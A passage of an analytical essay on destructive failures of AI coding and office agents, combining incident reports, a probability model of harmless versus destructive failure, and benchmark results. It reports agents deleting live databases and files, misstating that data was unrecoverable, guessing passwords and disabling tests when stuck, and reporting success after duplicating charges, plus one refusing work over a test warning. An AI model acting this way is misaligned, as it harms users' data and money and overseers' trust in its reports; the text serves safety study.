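In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. By his account, he had told the agent to change nothing without permission. It still deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged the deletion and called it unacceptable.

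A year later, Claude Opus 5 emptied a live database without using a delete command. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026) retells the developer's account from Reddit. The developer was reworking a website's comparison pages and had connected the agent directly to the site's database, with permission to run commands and fix problems by itself. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command that compares two versions of a database's structure. The command needs a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that it wipes and rebuilds, and the agent gave it the live database's address instead.

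The software wiped the database, as it always does with a scratch copy, and began to rebuild it from an old set of instructions. The wipe deleted the site's users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two of the 22 tables disappeared altogether because the instructions predated them. The agent noticed within minutes, stopped and told the developer what it had done.

The agent's command was wrong for the task because of one incorrect setting, a mistake that a weak agent would make more often than a strong one. The command still ran. A filter that looked for words like "delete" would probably have let it through, since its name suggests a harmless comparison. Unlike the agent at PocketOS, this one did not have to find a key, because the developer had already given it access. That makes the case better evidence about weak agents than PocketOS is, even though Opus 5 is a strong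 model.

In September 2026 a developer building software to analyse stock options lost 48,218 files in 103 seconds, as TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported. He had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to copy some files, then repair and test the copies without touching the originals. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) ("I broke something") describes eleven tasks, the first ten of which went well. The last was to rebuild the test area, which contained 614 folders that were really pointers to the developer's working files. When the agent cleaned up, it followed the pointers and deleted the files they led to.

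It deleted about 55,550 files, of which it was supposed to delete roughly 7,300. It also damaged the Git history, which normally lets a developer restore old versions. Git could still list thousands of file names, but their stored contents were gone.

A French report, *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, attributes the loss to a cleanup script that the agent had written itself. If so, the agent only had to write one working script, which then carried out all 55,550 deletions. The number of files is therefore a poor guide to how hard the damage was to do. Errors compound across an agent's own decisions, and here the agent made very few.

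The best-known case of the autumn may not have involved an agent. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reported a claim that an agent with access to a production server had wiped a finished season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a Swedish reality show. The claim came from a daily newspaper, according to *Un agent IA sans surveillance efface l'intégralité du montage d'une série télévisée*. The broadcaster, TV4, denied it, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). TV4 blames human error and a failed backup, according to *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season* (Prada, 2026). Nobody disputes the loss. The whole season needs a new edit, and the premiere has moved to 2027.

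| Case | What did the damage | Permission | Lost | Recovered | Whose account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | One request, after at least three ordinary calls | A token with access to the whole account, which the agent found | Live database and its backups | All data, within days | The customer and the hosting company |
| Replit, July 2025 | Deletion of a live database | Access to the live database | Records on executives and companies | Yes, by a rollback | The customer; Replit's chief executive acknowledged it |
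| Comparison website, July 2026 | One command with a wrong setting | Direct access to the live database | Contents of all 22 tables | Most of it could be | The developer only |
| Stock-options software, September 2026 | One cleanup script, after ten successful tasks | Access to the developer's files | 48,218 files and the local Git history | Unknown | The developer only, in a post since removed |
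| *The Challenge Sverige*, October 2026 | Disputed | Access to a production server, if it was an agent | The finished edit of a season | No; the show needs a new edit | A newspaper, which TV4 contradicts |

Two further reports from Tom's Hardware describe even simpler slips. In *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent mistook the user's home folder for a temporary backup and deleted it while trying to undo an error. Its explanation was "Sorry, typo". In *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, a clash between two variables (the named values a script uses to store things like folder locations) caused the deletion.

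These cases bear on the premise that most of a weak agent's errors affect nothing important. A typo, which is a failure of execution, usually produces an error message, but a typo in a folder's name can produce a valid command that deletes a different folder. Agents that make more slips will therefore make more destructive ones too, unless their slips are so bad that the commands don't run.

In most of the cases, the agent also mistook something real for something disposable. It took a live volume for a staging volume, a live database for a scratch copy, or a home folder for a temporary backup. Deleting what the agent had in mind would often have been reasonable. In Railway's explanation of the PocketOS deletion, Abdelwahab says that an agent often has a wrong picture of how staging and production differ, or none. The usual remedy is to give the agent a copy to work on, but the developer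 with the 614 folders had tried that, and his copy led back to the originals.

### What counts of incidents leave out

A handful of vivid cases can't show how often such things happen, so it makes sense to look at collections. The AI Incident Database, which gathers reports of harm involving AI, lists the PocketOS deletion as incident 1469. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker. Cyera sells security products, including one for controlling AI agents, so it benefits if the problem looks large. Its collection is most useful for finding the original reports.

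Even a complete list of accidents couldn't show how often runs end in damage, because it would leave out the runs in which an agent got confused and stopped. People rarely write about those runs. If the 188 accidents came from 20,000 comparable runs, about one run in 106 would have ended in damage. If they came from 20 million, it would be about one in 106,000. The list would be identical in both cases, but the first rate would weaken the breakdown argument, while the second would leave it fairly strong.

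The accidents that reach a list are also a biased sample. Someone has to notice the loss, trace it to an agent and be willing to talk about it. A lone developer may post about it on Reddit the same evening, while a bank has good reasons to keep quiet. Stories also spread further when the agent says something memorable. The post about the 48,218 files, in which the agent told its user to stop and read because it had broken something, drew more than 1,400 replies in five days. Some lists will include too many cases as well. Anyone who logged the Swedish season in the first days would have recorded an AI accident that the broadcaster says never happened.

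Another bias matters more for weak agents. The models named in these reports, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5, were among the strongest available when the accidents happened. That could be because weaker agents fail before they reach anything valuable, because people don't connect them to live databases, because people use them less, or because nobody is surprised enough to report it when a cheap model causes damage. We can't tell from the lists which of these explanations are right.

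Tests that record every run give better evidence on this point. *CAREFUL-Bench* used simulated services, so nobody lost anything, but Llama-xLAM-2-8B's unrequested calls at least show that a small model can issue a valid destructive command.

The collections also don't show whether agents are worse than people. People have always sometimes deleted the wrong thing. If TV4 is right, it lost a whole season's edit because of a person and a bad backup, and AI wasn't involved. A fair comparison would need to count how many deletions people and agents each attempt and what share go wrong.

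The accidents show that a capable agent can ignore a written rule, and that one valid command can delete a firm's records along with the backups the firm thought it had. One well-documented case, such as PocketOS, is enough to prove that both are possible. The cases also show how the damage happens, which is useful to anyone who wants to prevent it.

### Losses that stayed local

Someone who expects weak agents to fail harmlessly can accept nearly all of this and still not be very worried. The losses were local, affecting one software firm and its customers, one website and one developer's folders. In the Swedish case, a single television season was lost. PocketOS and Lemkin got their data back, and the owner of the comparison website could restore most of it. Several of the agents noticed the damage and reported it at once. Accidents also lead to fixes. Railway now delays every deletion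 by 48 hours, so the request that emptied PocketOS's volume would now cause only an inconvenience.

That is a fair description of the record, but it differs from the breakdown argument, which was that agents would fail before they reached anything valuable. These agents did reach something valuable, and other people's precautions limited the loss. PocketOS recovered because Railway had kept copies that PocketOS didn't know about and that the agent's token couldn't reach.

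Railway could not restore a later customer's data. In the support request *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad reports that a database command wiped the bookings and financial records of a children's science-education business. The customer does not say whether a person or an agent ran it. Having read about PocketOS, the customer asked Railway for the same rescue. The customer was told that Railway keeps snapshots for cases like PocketOS, where the agent deleted the volume itself. Here the command had erased only the volume's contents, so Railway had nothing to roll back without the customer's own backups. The customer was left trying to piece the data together from the database's internal logs.

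At Railway, deleting a whole volume was easier to recover from than deleting its contents, though it sounds worse. An agent would need to know a lot about the hosting company to predict that. The two commands take equal skill, so a clumsy agent is about as likely to send the one nobody can undo as the other.

Recovering data also doesn't undo the harm done while it was missing. PocketOS got its reservations back, but only after its customers had spent a Saturday facing people whose bookings they couldn't find. The harm could be more serious at a hospital, where losing medication records for the same 30 hours could injure patients before anyone restored the files.

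The fact that the losses were local is harder to answer, because in each case the permissions covered only one customer's account, one website or one developer's computer, and the damage went no further. This fits the reply that harm depends on access. It also fits the view that no single account anywhere gives access to anything much bigger. Deciding between them requires looking at systems with much wider reach than a car-rental database.

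## How the odds of harmless and destructive failure compare

A run that ends in a harmless failure can't go on to destroy anything. An agent that gets stuck at step 4 never reaches the database it would have deleted at step 20. So the danger depends partly on which kind of failure tends to come first. Statisticians call this a problem of competing risks.

### Three results for every step

Suppose each step of a task has one of three results:

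- The step goes right, with probability *s*, and the agent moves on.
- The run ends harmlessly, with probability *h*, because the agent crashes, gives up or gets hopelessly lost.
- The agent destroys something, with probability *d*, and the run ends there.

These are the only possibilities, so *s* + *h* + *d* = 1. The chance of destruction at the first step is *d*. To destroy something at the second step, the agent must first get one step right, so the chance is *s* × *d*. For the third step it is *s*² × *d*, and so on. Over *n* steps these chances add up to *d* × (1 + *s* + *s*² + … + *s*ⁿ⁻¹). The sum in brackets equals (1 − *s*ⁿ)/(1 − *s*), and 1 − *s* is the same as *h* + *d*, so:

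chance of destruction within *n* steps = *d*/(*h* + *d*) × (1 − *s*ⁿ)

Here 1 − *s*ⁿ is the chance that something goes wrong before the agent finishes the task, and *d*/(*h* + *d*) is the share of those failures that are destructive. An agent can therefore be fairly safe because it rarely fails, or because nearly all of its failures are harmless. The breakdown argument relies on harmless failures being far more common than destructive ones.

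The formula is a standard result, which *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) applies to agents that go beyond what their operators approved. None of the 102 agent-safety tests that Bouke examined reported everything needed to estimate the probabilities, and 79 didn't separate agents that ran out of steps from agents that failed in other ways. The numbers below are therefore only illustrative.

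The comparisons between agents use *d* = 0.001, or one destructive step in a thousand, which is probably too high for ordinary work. Only 0.8% of the calls Anthropic studied looked irreversible, so one in eight of those would have to be a harmful mistake to reach that rate. But the comparisons would barely change if *d* were ten times smaller for every agent.

### Two agents and thirty steps

In a hypothetical case, a clumsy agent and a skilled one each have a 30-step task. They are equally likely to destroy something at any given step, but the clumsy agent is 49 times as likely to fail harmlessly.

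| | Clumsy agent | Skilled agent |
|---|---|---|
| Step goes right (*s*) | 0.95 | 0.998 |
| Step ends the run harmlessly (*h*) | 0.049 | 0.001 |
| Step destroys something (*d*) | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Run finishes the task | 21.5% | 94.2% |
| Run fails, harmlessly or not | 78.5% | 5.8% |
| Share of failures that are destructive | 2% | 50% |
| **Run destroys something** | **1.6%** | **2.9%** |

The skilled agent is no more likely than the clumsy one to destroy something at any single step, but it is nearly twice as likely to do so over a whole run because its runs last longer. On average, the clumsy agent attempts 15.7 steps before its run ends and the skilled agent attempts 29.1. Multiplying those by the one-in-a-thousand chance of destruction at each step gives the 1.6% and the 2.9%.

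So breaking down early cuts the risk of destruction by only about half over 30 steps, but it matters much more in longer tasks. The clumsy agent's risk never exceeds 2%, however long the task, because it will almost certainly have failed by step 100. The skilled agent's risk over 500 steps is about 32%.

A more skilled agent may also make fewer destructive mistakes. If *s* stays at 0.998, the skilled agent's *d* must fall from 0.001 to about 0.00054 for it to be as safe as the clumsy agent over 30 steps. Over 500 steps, *d* must fall to about 0.00006, a sixteenth of its original value.

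### When a harmless failure doesn't end the work

Agents often recover from harmless errors, as the results on long tasks suggest. If an agent recovers from all of them, only a destructive action can end its run early, and the chance of destruction becomes 1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ. For *d* = 0.001 and 30 steps, that is about 3.0%. The clumsy agent's risk would nearly double if a better scaffold caught its crashes and put it back to work, even though its judgment hadn't changed. (Retries take extra tool calls, which would raise the figure slightly.)

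People can also remove the protection by restarting the agent. Suppose the clumsy agent's owner reruns it after every harmless failure until it either finishes the task or destroys something. It would need more than four runs on average and would have a 6.8% chance of destroying something, compared with 3.0% for the skilled agent under the same policy. Rerunning therefore makes the clumsy agent the more dangerous of the two, although it is safer if its owner gives up after one failure.

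A failed run isn't necessarily harmless either. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), which tests agents on email, calendars and support tickets, found that in some runs agents missed their goal and also changed things they shouldn't have. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), 16 models abandoned at most 0.5% of their runs on average, but made unwanted changes in 1.5% to 25.2%, depending on the hazards in the task. Giving up offers little protection when agents do it so rarely. But many of the unwanted changes may have been easy to reverse, and giving up is only one kind of harmless failure, so we can't calculate *d*/(*h* + *d*) from these figures.

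### Whether every step is equally risky

The formula assumes that step 29 is exactly as risky as step 2. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gave this assumption some early support. It reanalysed METR's data on 170 tasks and found that a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a human fitted the data about as well as METR's own curve did.

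If an agent's chance of failing is constant throughout a task, the agent has a half-life, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time (its 50% time horizon). Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's half-life was 59 minutes, so it should have succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which is fairly close. Ord took the pattern as a sign that agents weren't good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

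Ord changed his mind in February 2026, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* he credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton fitted a curve that let the failure rate change during a task, and for every AI model the fitted rate fell as the task went on. If that is right, an agent that gets through the early steps is more likely to get through the later ones than the simple formula implies.

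But a falling curve can also come from mixing easy and hard tasks, a possibility Ord raised in a 2025 footnote. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are hard, and it has a 10% chance of failing at each step of a hard task and a 1% chance at each step of an easy one. Its average failure rate at the first step is 5.5%. By step 21 it has already failed most of the hard tasks, so most of the surviving runs are easy ones and the average is about 2.2%, even though the risk within each task has not changed. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the usual curves of success against task length are consistent with a failure rate that stays constant or even rises within each task.

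Zhao also tested the question more directly, using chains of simple arithmetic in which a program could check every step. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got all 24 steps right in 87% of runs on a 24-step chain, but got the same 24 steps right in only 72% of runs when they began a 48-step chain. This seems to be mainly because the longer task came with longer lists of numbers to look things up in. When the model started the second half as a fresh task, with the correct starting value, it made errors about as rarely as in a short chain.

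An agent's mistakes can also make further mistakes more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with a history with a chosen share of errors. The more errors in the history, the worse the models did at turn 100. Larger models did better with long histories, but not with histories full of mistakes. Models that reasoned before each answer avoided the problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

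This probably matters most for cheap agents that don't reason much before acting. After one error they would be more likely to make another, so they might break down even sooner than the formula predicts. Breaking down sooner would make them safer if the extra errors were harmless, but not if some of them deleted things. We can't learn which from the running-total task, because it contained nothing to destroy.

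The same limitation applies to the work of Ord and Zhao, which measured all kinds of failure together. Destructive failures could follow a different pattern. Suppose *d* is zero for the first 15 steps and 0.002 for the last 15, perhaps because the agent reads files before it changes them. The clumsy agent's risk falls from 1.6% to 1.0%, because more than half of its runs end before step 16, while the skilled agent's risk stays at 2.9%.

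### When obstacles cause the damage

Sometimes the danger comes from meeting an obstacle, not from how far the agent has got. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took software repairs that agents could complete and added obstacles, such as a read-only source folder. Agents could not get past some of these obstacles without outside help. The team ran eight models and recorded when in each run the agent had seen enough to know it was stuck.

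Every unsafe request the researchers detected came after that point. These included guessing administrator passwords, reading protected credentials and disabling the tests that the repair was supposed to pass. Agents typically reached that point after seven or eight steps and could take up to 80, so we would expect many of the requests to come later anyway, but it is still striking that none came before.

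In 3.89% of runs that needed outside help, the agent made an unsafe request after the need arose. This fell to 0.68% when agents had a tool for handing the problem to a person. With the tool, some runs ended harmlessly instead of continuing to a potentially destructive step, which raised *h* and lowered *d* in the formula.

Some of these requests would not have destroyed anything, and some failed. But *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents that operate a desktop computer, describes similar behaviour that affected a user's work more directly. When an unexpected prompt appeared, one agent repeatedly killed the office program and ignored the program's warnings about recovering documents.

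The comparison between the two agents changes if destruction depends on errors instead of steps. If one error in twenty leads to something destructive and the rest end the run harmlessly, the clumsy agent, which goes wrong at 5% of steps, would destroy something in 3.9% of its 30-step runs. The skilled agent, which goes wrong at 0.2% of steps, would do so in 0.3%. The clumsy agent is more dangerous in this case because it makes more errors, whereas the skilled agent is more dangerous when every step carries the same risk, since it takes more steps.

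Real agents probably face both kinds of risk. The PocketOS deletion began with an obstacle, but the agent that wiped the comparison website's database wasn't stuck.

### Ten thousand runs

The difference between 1.6% and 2.9% is small in a single run but adds up over many. Over 10,000 runs, the clumsy agent in the table would destroy something about 157 times and the skilled agent about 291 times. If the skilled agent recovered from all of its harmless errors, it would destroy something about 296 times.

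Even a very rare destructive failure will probably happen if an agent runs enough times. If one run in 10,000 is destructive, a company that tests an agent 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no destructive runs, but it should expect about 100 in the first million.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predicted such events by estimating how likely each test prompt was to produce a harmful answer, even if it hadn't produced one yet, and extrapolating from the riskiest prompts. Using 900 prompts, they could usually predict the highest risk among 90,000 to within a factor of ten. A few unusual prompts often accounted for much of the risk. The prompts were mostly questions about dangerous substances, not tool calls, but if agents are similar, an average *d* could hide a few tasks that are far more dangerous than the rest.

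The expected number of losses is the same whether or not the runs are independent, but the losses cluster differently. Suppose 10,000 hospitals each run a copy of the same agent once, and each copy has a one in 10,000 chance of wiping its hospital's records. On average, one hospital loses its records. If the copies fail independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one hospital loses its records, but hardly any chance that more than five do. If a shared flaw means that either all the copies fail or none do, there is a 0.01% chance that all 10,000 hospitals lose their records at once and a 99.99% chance that nothing happens. When each agent can affect only one hospital, only the shared flaw could cause a catastrophe.

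There is good evidence that copies share flaws. GPT-5's tendency to pass or fail a task every time holds more widely in METR's data. Zhao cites an analysis in which 83% of the sets of repeated attempts had all successes or all failures. If the attempts had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%.

Using a different model helps less than one might hope, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. This agreement was higher among more accurate models. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in financial markets, found that two strong models from different companies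 made more similar errors than two weak models from the same company.

Programs written by different coding agents can fail on the same inputs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) ran 48 programs, written by different agents from one specification, on a million test cases. At least two programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 if their failures had been independent. Many had made the same geometrical mistake, drawing a circle through three points when they needed the smallest circle around them. Having three programs vote on each answer still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but a vote helps only if it comes before an irreversible action.

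*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) goes further and puts the correlation between failures near one for agents built on the same model. That seems too high as a general rule, because the errors measured by Hägele and colleagues varied a lot from run to run, and copies that fail unpredictably won't all fail together. Combining several attempts also partly cancelled out the random errors, which made the remaining errors more consistent.

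Thousands of copies could do damage at once only if something triggered their shared flaw at the same time. An update that changes what a common command does could trigger it, if the update reached every agent on the same morning. Without a shared trigger, even identical agents would make their mistakes on different days, and people would have time to respond to the first few.

### From destruction to catastrophe

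Most destructive actions couldn't cause a catastrophe. If *r* is the share that could, the chance that a run causes a catastrophe by itself is *r* times the chance that it destroys something. If no agent has a tool that could cause a catastrophe with one action, *r* is zero. Ten billion runs would then cause no catastrophe, unless many smaller losses happened at once and added up to one.

If *r* is above zero, the number of runs matters. Suppose agents like the skilled one make a billion runs a year, and one destructive action in a million has catastrophic reach. The formula then predicts 29 catastrophes a year. Nothing like that is happening, so at least one of these invented figures must be far too high. But even a very small *r* can matter. With *r* at one in a billion, the same agents would cause about one catastrophe every 34 years.

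Permissions affect *d* as well as *r*, because an attempt that the software blocks doesn't destroy anything. Bouke splits the risk into the chance that an agent attempts something out of bounds and the chance that its surroundings let the attempt succeed. In one test that Bouke cites, the agent attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs but carried it out in only 3. Halving either chance halves the risk at each step, so an operator who can't improve an agent's judgment can get the same benefit from stricter permissions.

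The calculation leaves three disputes open. The most basic is how *d* changes with skill. The clumsy agent looked safer in the table only because its *d* was no higher than the skilled agent's. If its *d* were 0.005 instead, with *s* still at 0.95, its frequent failures would be a poor reason to think it safe. It would fail to finish nearly four-fifths of its runs, but it would still destroy something in 7.9% of all runs.

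People also disagree about how large reach can be. Someone who thinks no single action can do catastrophic damage should set *r* to zero for a lone agent and worry only about prolonged attacks or many copies failing together. But if a single action through one of a few systems could do such damage, we need to know which systems those are and whether any agent can operate them.

The remaining dispute is about which agents get access, since *r* can differ between the two. If owners gave the skilled agent ten times the clumsy agent's *r*, it would be nearly 19 times as likely to cause a catastrophe, even though it is less than twice as likely to destroy something. Owners would create such a gap if they refused to trust an agent with large jobs after watching it fail at small ones. But they might instead blame the failures on missing permissions and grant more.

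## Whether judgment improves along with skill

The clumsy agent and the skilled agent in the 30-step comparison were equally likely to destroy something at any given step, but real agents may differ. If judgment improves along with execution skill, agents capable of great harm will mostly foresee it and hold back, and agents that can't foresee it will be too clumsy to get far. If judgment lags behind skill, there will be a dangerous middle range of agents that can work with powerful tools for hours but are no better than before at foreseeing what the tools will do.

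A small improvement in judgment isn't enough. Over 500 steps, the skilled agent was as safe as the clumsy one only if it made destructive mistakes at one-sixteenth the rate. It also matters whether judgment improves by itself as models become more capable or only when developers train for it, because some developers won't.

### Fewer violations in newer models

The best evidence that judgment and skill improve together is in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Some of the tasks came from GAIA, a set of 165 research problems that agents solve using the web and files. Another 26 came from τ-bench, in which the agent handles customer service for an airline and can change bookings and issue refunds. The researchers ran every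 task five times.

The study measured how often agents broke the rules separately from how much harm the violations did. Compliance is the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule, such as the rule to check a customer's identity. Harm severity covers only the tasks with a violation, and weights the worst violation in each at 0.25 if minor, 0.5 if moderate and 1 if severe. Risk is the chance of a violation multiplied by the average weight. An agent that commits a minor violation in 20% of its tasks has a risk of 0.05, and so does an agent that commits a severe one in 5%. The separate figures are useful because the risk score doesn't distinguish these two agents, and most people would rather employ the first.

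Newer models broke the rules much less often, and the most capable model from each company followed them best, as we would expect if judgment and skill improved together. Most violations were minor or moderate, and the most common were wrong charges and refunds.

However, the severity scale counts a severe violation, its highest category, only four times as much as a minor one. This is reasonable for an airline's service desk, where an agent can't do much worse than expose a customer's data, but the results have little bearing on agents with tools that can do more damage. A language model judged the violations and may have missed some.

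Consistency improved much less than compliance. Rabanser and colleagues score an agent's consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of its attempts that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds in three attempts out of five scores 0.04. Even the newest models had only modest scores, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. *The Hot Mess of AI* similarly found that capable models still fail differently from run to run. The score doesn't measure caution, but if caution varies in the same way, an agent that asks before deleting a file on one run might delete it without asking on another.

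The researchers also asked the agents after each task how confident they were that they had succeeded. Newer models were better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. But an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't help identify which tasks it failed. Newer models were better at telling their failures from their successes on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models were worse. Recognizing a failure afterwards is probably easier than foreseeing it, so this mixed result is discouraging evidence about whether judgment improves with skill.

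Rabanser and colleagues suspect that companies have deliberately trained their models for safety and calibration, though they can't confirm it from outside. If they are right, greater skill alone doesn't explain the decline in violations.

The companies' own tests mostly show progress too. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model is significantly less likely than the older GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions while browsing or doing office work. These actions include unauthorized transactions, data loss and getting around controls.

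Anthropic's models haven't improved as steadily. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, the model behaves about as well as Opus 4.8, slightly worse than the earlier Mythos Preview, and better than all other previous Claude models. It still sometimes takes "reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals".

A better-behaved model can still pose more risk. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Mythos Preview, describes that model as both the best-aligned Anthropic had released and the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. A more capable model can do more harm when it misbehaves, and its methods are harder for people to check. In the probability model, *d* may fall while *r* rises. If destructive actions become half as common but three times as likely to have catastrophic reach, the risk of catastrophe rises by half.

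### Equally helpful, unequally careful

Comparing models of similar skill is a more direct test of whether judgment depends on skill. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) tested 28 model set-ups on ToolEmu, a collection of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but leave out something important. For example, one user asks the agent to free up space on a nearly full disk but doesn't tell it to keep important files.

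Another model then scores each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Plaut removed every reference to safety from the instructions for scoring helpfulness, so an agent could earn full marks by completing a task recklessly. He used two different models as graders. The figures below average their scores for eight of the set-ups:

| Model | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.28 | 1.13 |
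| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.16 | 1.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.40 | 1.28 |
| Qwen 3 32B, with reasoning | 2.70 | 1.50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.58 | 1.56 |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.50 | 2.01 |
| GPT-5 | 2.58 | 2.45 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.59 | 2.26 |

Helpfulness nearly doubles from the smallest to the largest Llama model, while safety hardly changes. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 are equally helpful, but GPT-5 is much safer. GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3 32B are in the dangerous middle range on these tasks, because they do the work about as well as GPT-5 but have safety scores closer to those of the small Llama models.

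GPT-5's better judgment could still come from greater skill, because it is more capable than GPT-4.1 in other ways that these tasks may be too easy to show. But GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in its family, is also safer than GPT-4.1, and a change in how OpenAI trained its models explains that more easily than skill does. GPT-5.2, released after GPT-5, scored slightly lower for safety with both graders.

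Li, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *ClawsBench*, also found no steady link between skill and safety. They built imitations of Gmail, Slack and Google's calendar, documents and file storage, and tested six models on 44 tasks. Twenty of the tasks measured useful work. The other 24 tempted the agent to do something harmful, such as sharing a folder of confidential contracts with outsiders. When the scaffold gave agents full instructions, they did something unsafe in 7% to 33% of their runs on those 24 tasks, depending on the model and the scaffold. All six models ran on one scaffold, OpenClaw, with these results:

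| Model | Useful tasks completed | Runs with an unsafe action | 95% range for unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% | 23% | 8–40% |
| GLM-5 | 60% | 23% | 10–38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 10% | 3–19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56% | 13% | 3–27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 7% | 0–15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 39% | 23% | 11–35% |

The most successful model was as unsafe as the least successful one. GPT-5.4 had the lowest unsafe rate, partly because it sometimes refused to work. In 39 runs it gave up after seeing a warning that authentication was disabled, which was only a feature of the test. The ranges are wide because there were only 24 tasks, so a moderate link between skill and safety is still possible. The researchers also designed those tasks to provoke violations, so ordinary office work would probably produce fewer.

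The instructions had a clearer effect. Without them, the six models completed 0% to 8% of the useful tasks and took unsafe actions in at most 4% of runs. Many runs ended within three steps. The researchers describe these agents as "safe only because they cannot act", which matches the breakdown argument's prediction. But that safety disappeared once the agents had the instructions. The same model, Opus 4.6, went from completing 0% of the useful tasks to completing 63%, and its rate of unsafe actions rose from 0% to 23%.

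The instructions consisted of manuals for the tools and ten general rules, five of them about safety. On Google's own scaffold, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite took unsafe actions in 48% of runs with the manuals alone and in 33% with the rules added. But rules can also cause unsafe actions. One rule told agents to reject instructions hidden in documents. Sonnet 4.6 read a legal notice that said not to amend some contracts yet, mistook it for one of these hidden instructions, and changed all five contracts.

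More skilled models did make different kinds of mistakes. Flash-Lite made up financial figures, whereas stronger models more often misread what a situation called for. When a user asked for a one-time cleanup of a mailbox, Opus 4.6 created more than 23 permanent filters. Users are less likely to distrust an agent after a mistake like this than after an invented figure, because the filters work and make the agent look competent.

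### Checking before trying again

Judgment and skill go together more closely when an agent can check the facts for itself. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) studied what agents do when they can't tell whether an action worked. Suppose an agent charges a customer's card and the billing service doesn't answer. If the charge failed, the agent should retry it. But if the charge went through and only the reply got lost, retrying will charge the customer twice.

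A careful agent that gets no reply after charging a customer checks the customer's charges before trying again. Li tested nine models on simulated services for billing, email, social media and other work. When an action succeeded but the reply was lost, six frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, repeated the action in 0.5% of runs. Two weaker models, GPT-5.4 mini and Microsoft's MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, repeated it in 18%. When the service wrongly reported an error instead, the frontier models repeated the action in 8% of runs and the weaker models in 47%.

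The instructions in these tests told the agents to do everything exactly once. When Li removed that instruction, the weaker and faster models repeated actions much more often, but the strongest models were unaffected. On this kind of problem, the stronger models also have better judgment.

The frontier models did much worse when the original request was still on its way. A lookup then finds nothing, so the agent sends the request again and both copies eventually take effect. The models duplicated the action in 56% of these runs.

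Li proves that checking alone cannot solve this problem. An agent that always completes its task must eventually resend a charge that failed. Until it does, a slow charge looks the same as a failed one, so the agent will also resend a slow charge if the delay is long enough. It can avoid the duplicate only if it knows the longest possible delay and waits that long, if the service can recognize repeated requests, or if it stops and asks someone.

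The agents could ask a simulated human operator for help. When a service had no lookup, the frontier models asked in 87% of uncertain cases and duplicated only 13% of actions. When there was a lookup, they usually trusted it and duplicated 28% to 31% of the actions that couldn't safely be repeated. They were good at checking but poor at recognizing when a check couldn't settle the question. This may be improving, since GPT-6 Astra duplicated 25% of the slow requests, compared with 65% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

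A change to the services reduced duplicates more than any difference between models did. Li let agents attach a unique key to every request so that the service would ignore a second copy, and the overall rate of duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. Without such protection, people may not find out about a duplicate until a customer complains, because agents reported success in 90% of the runs in which they had made one.

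### Caution that stays with familiar tools

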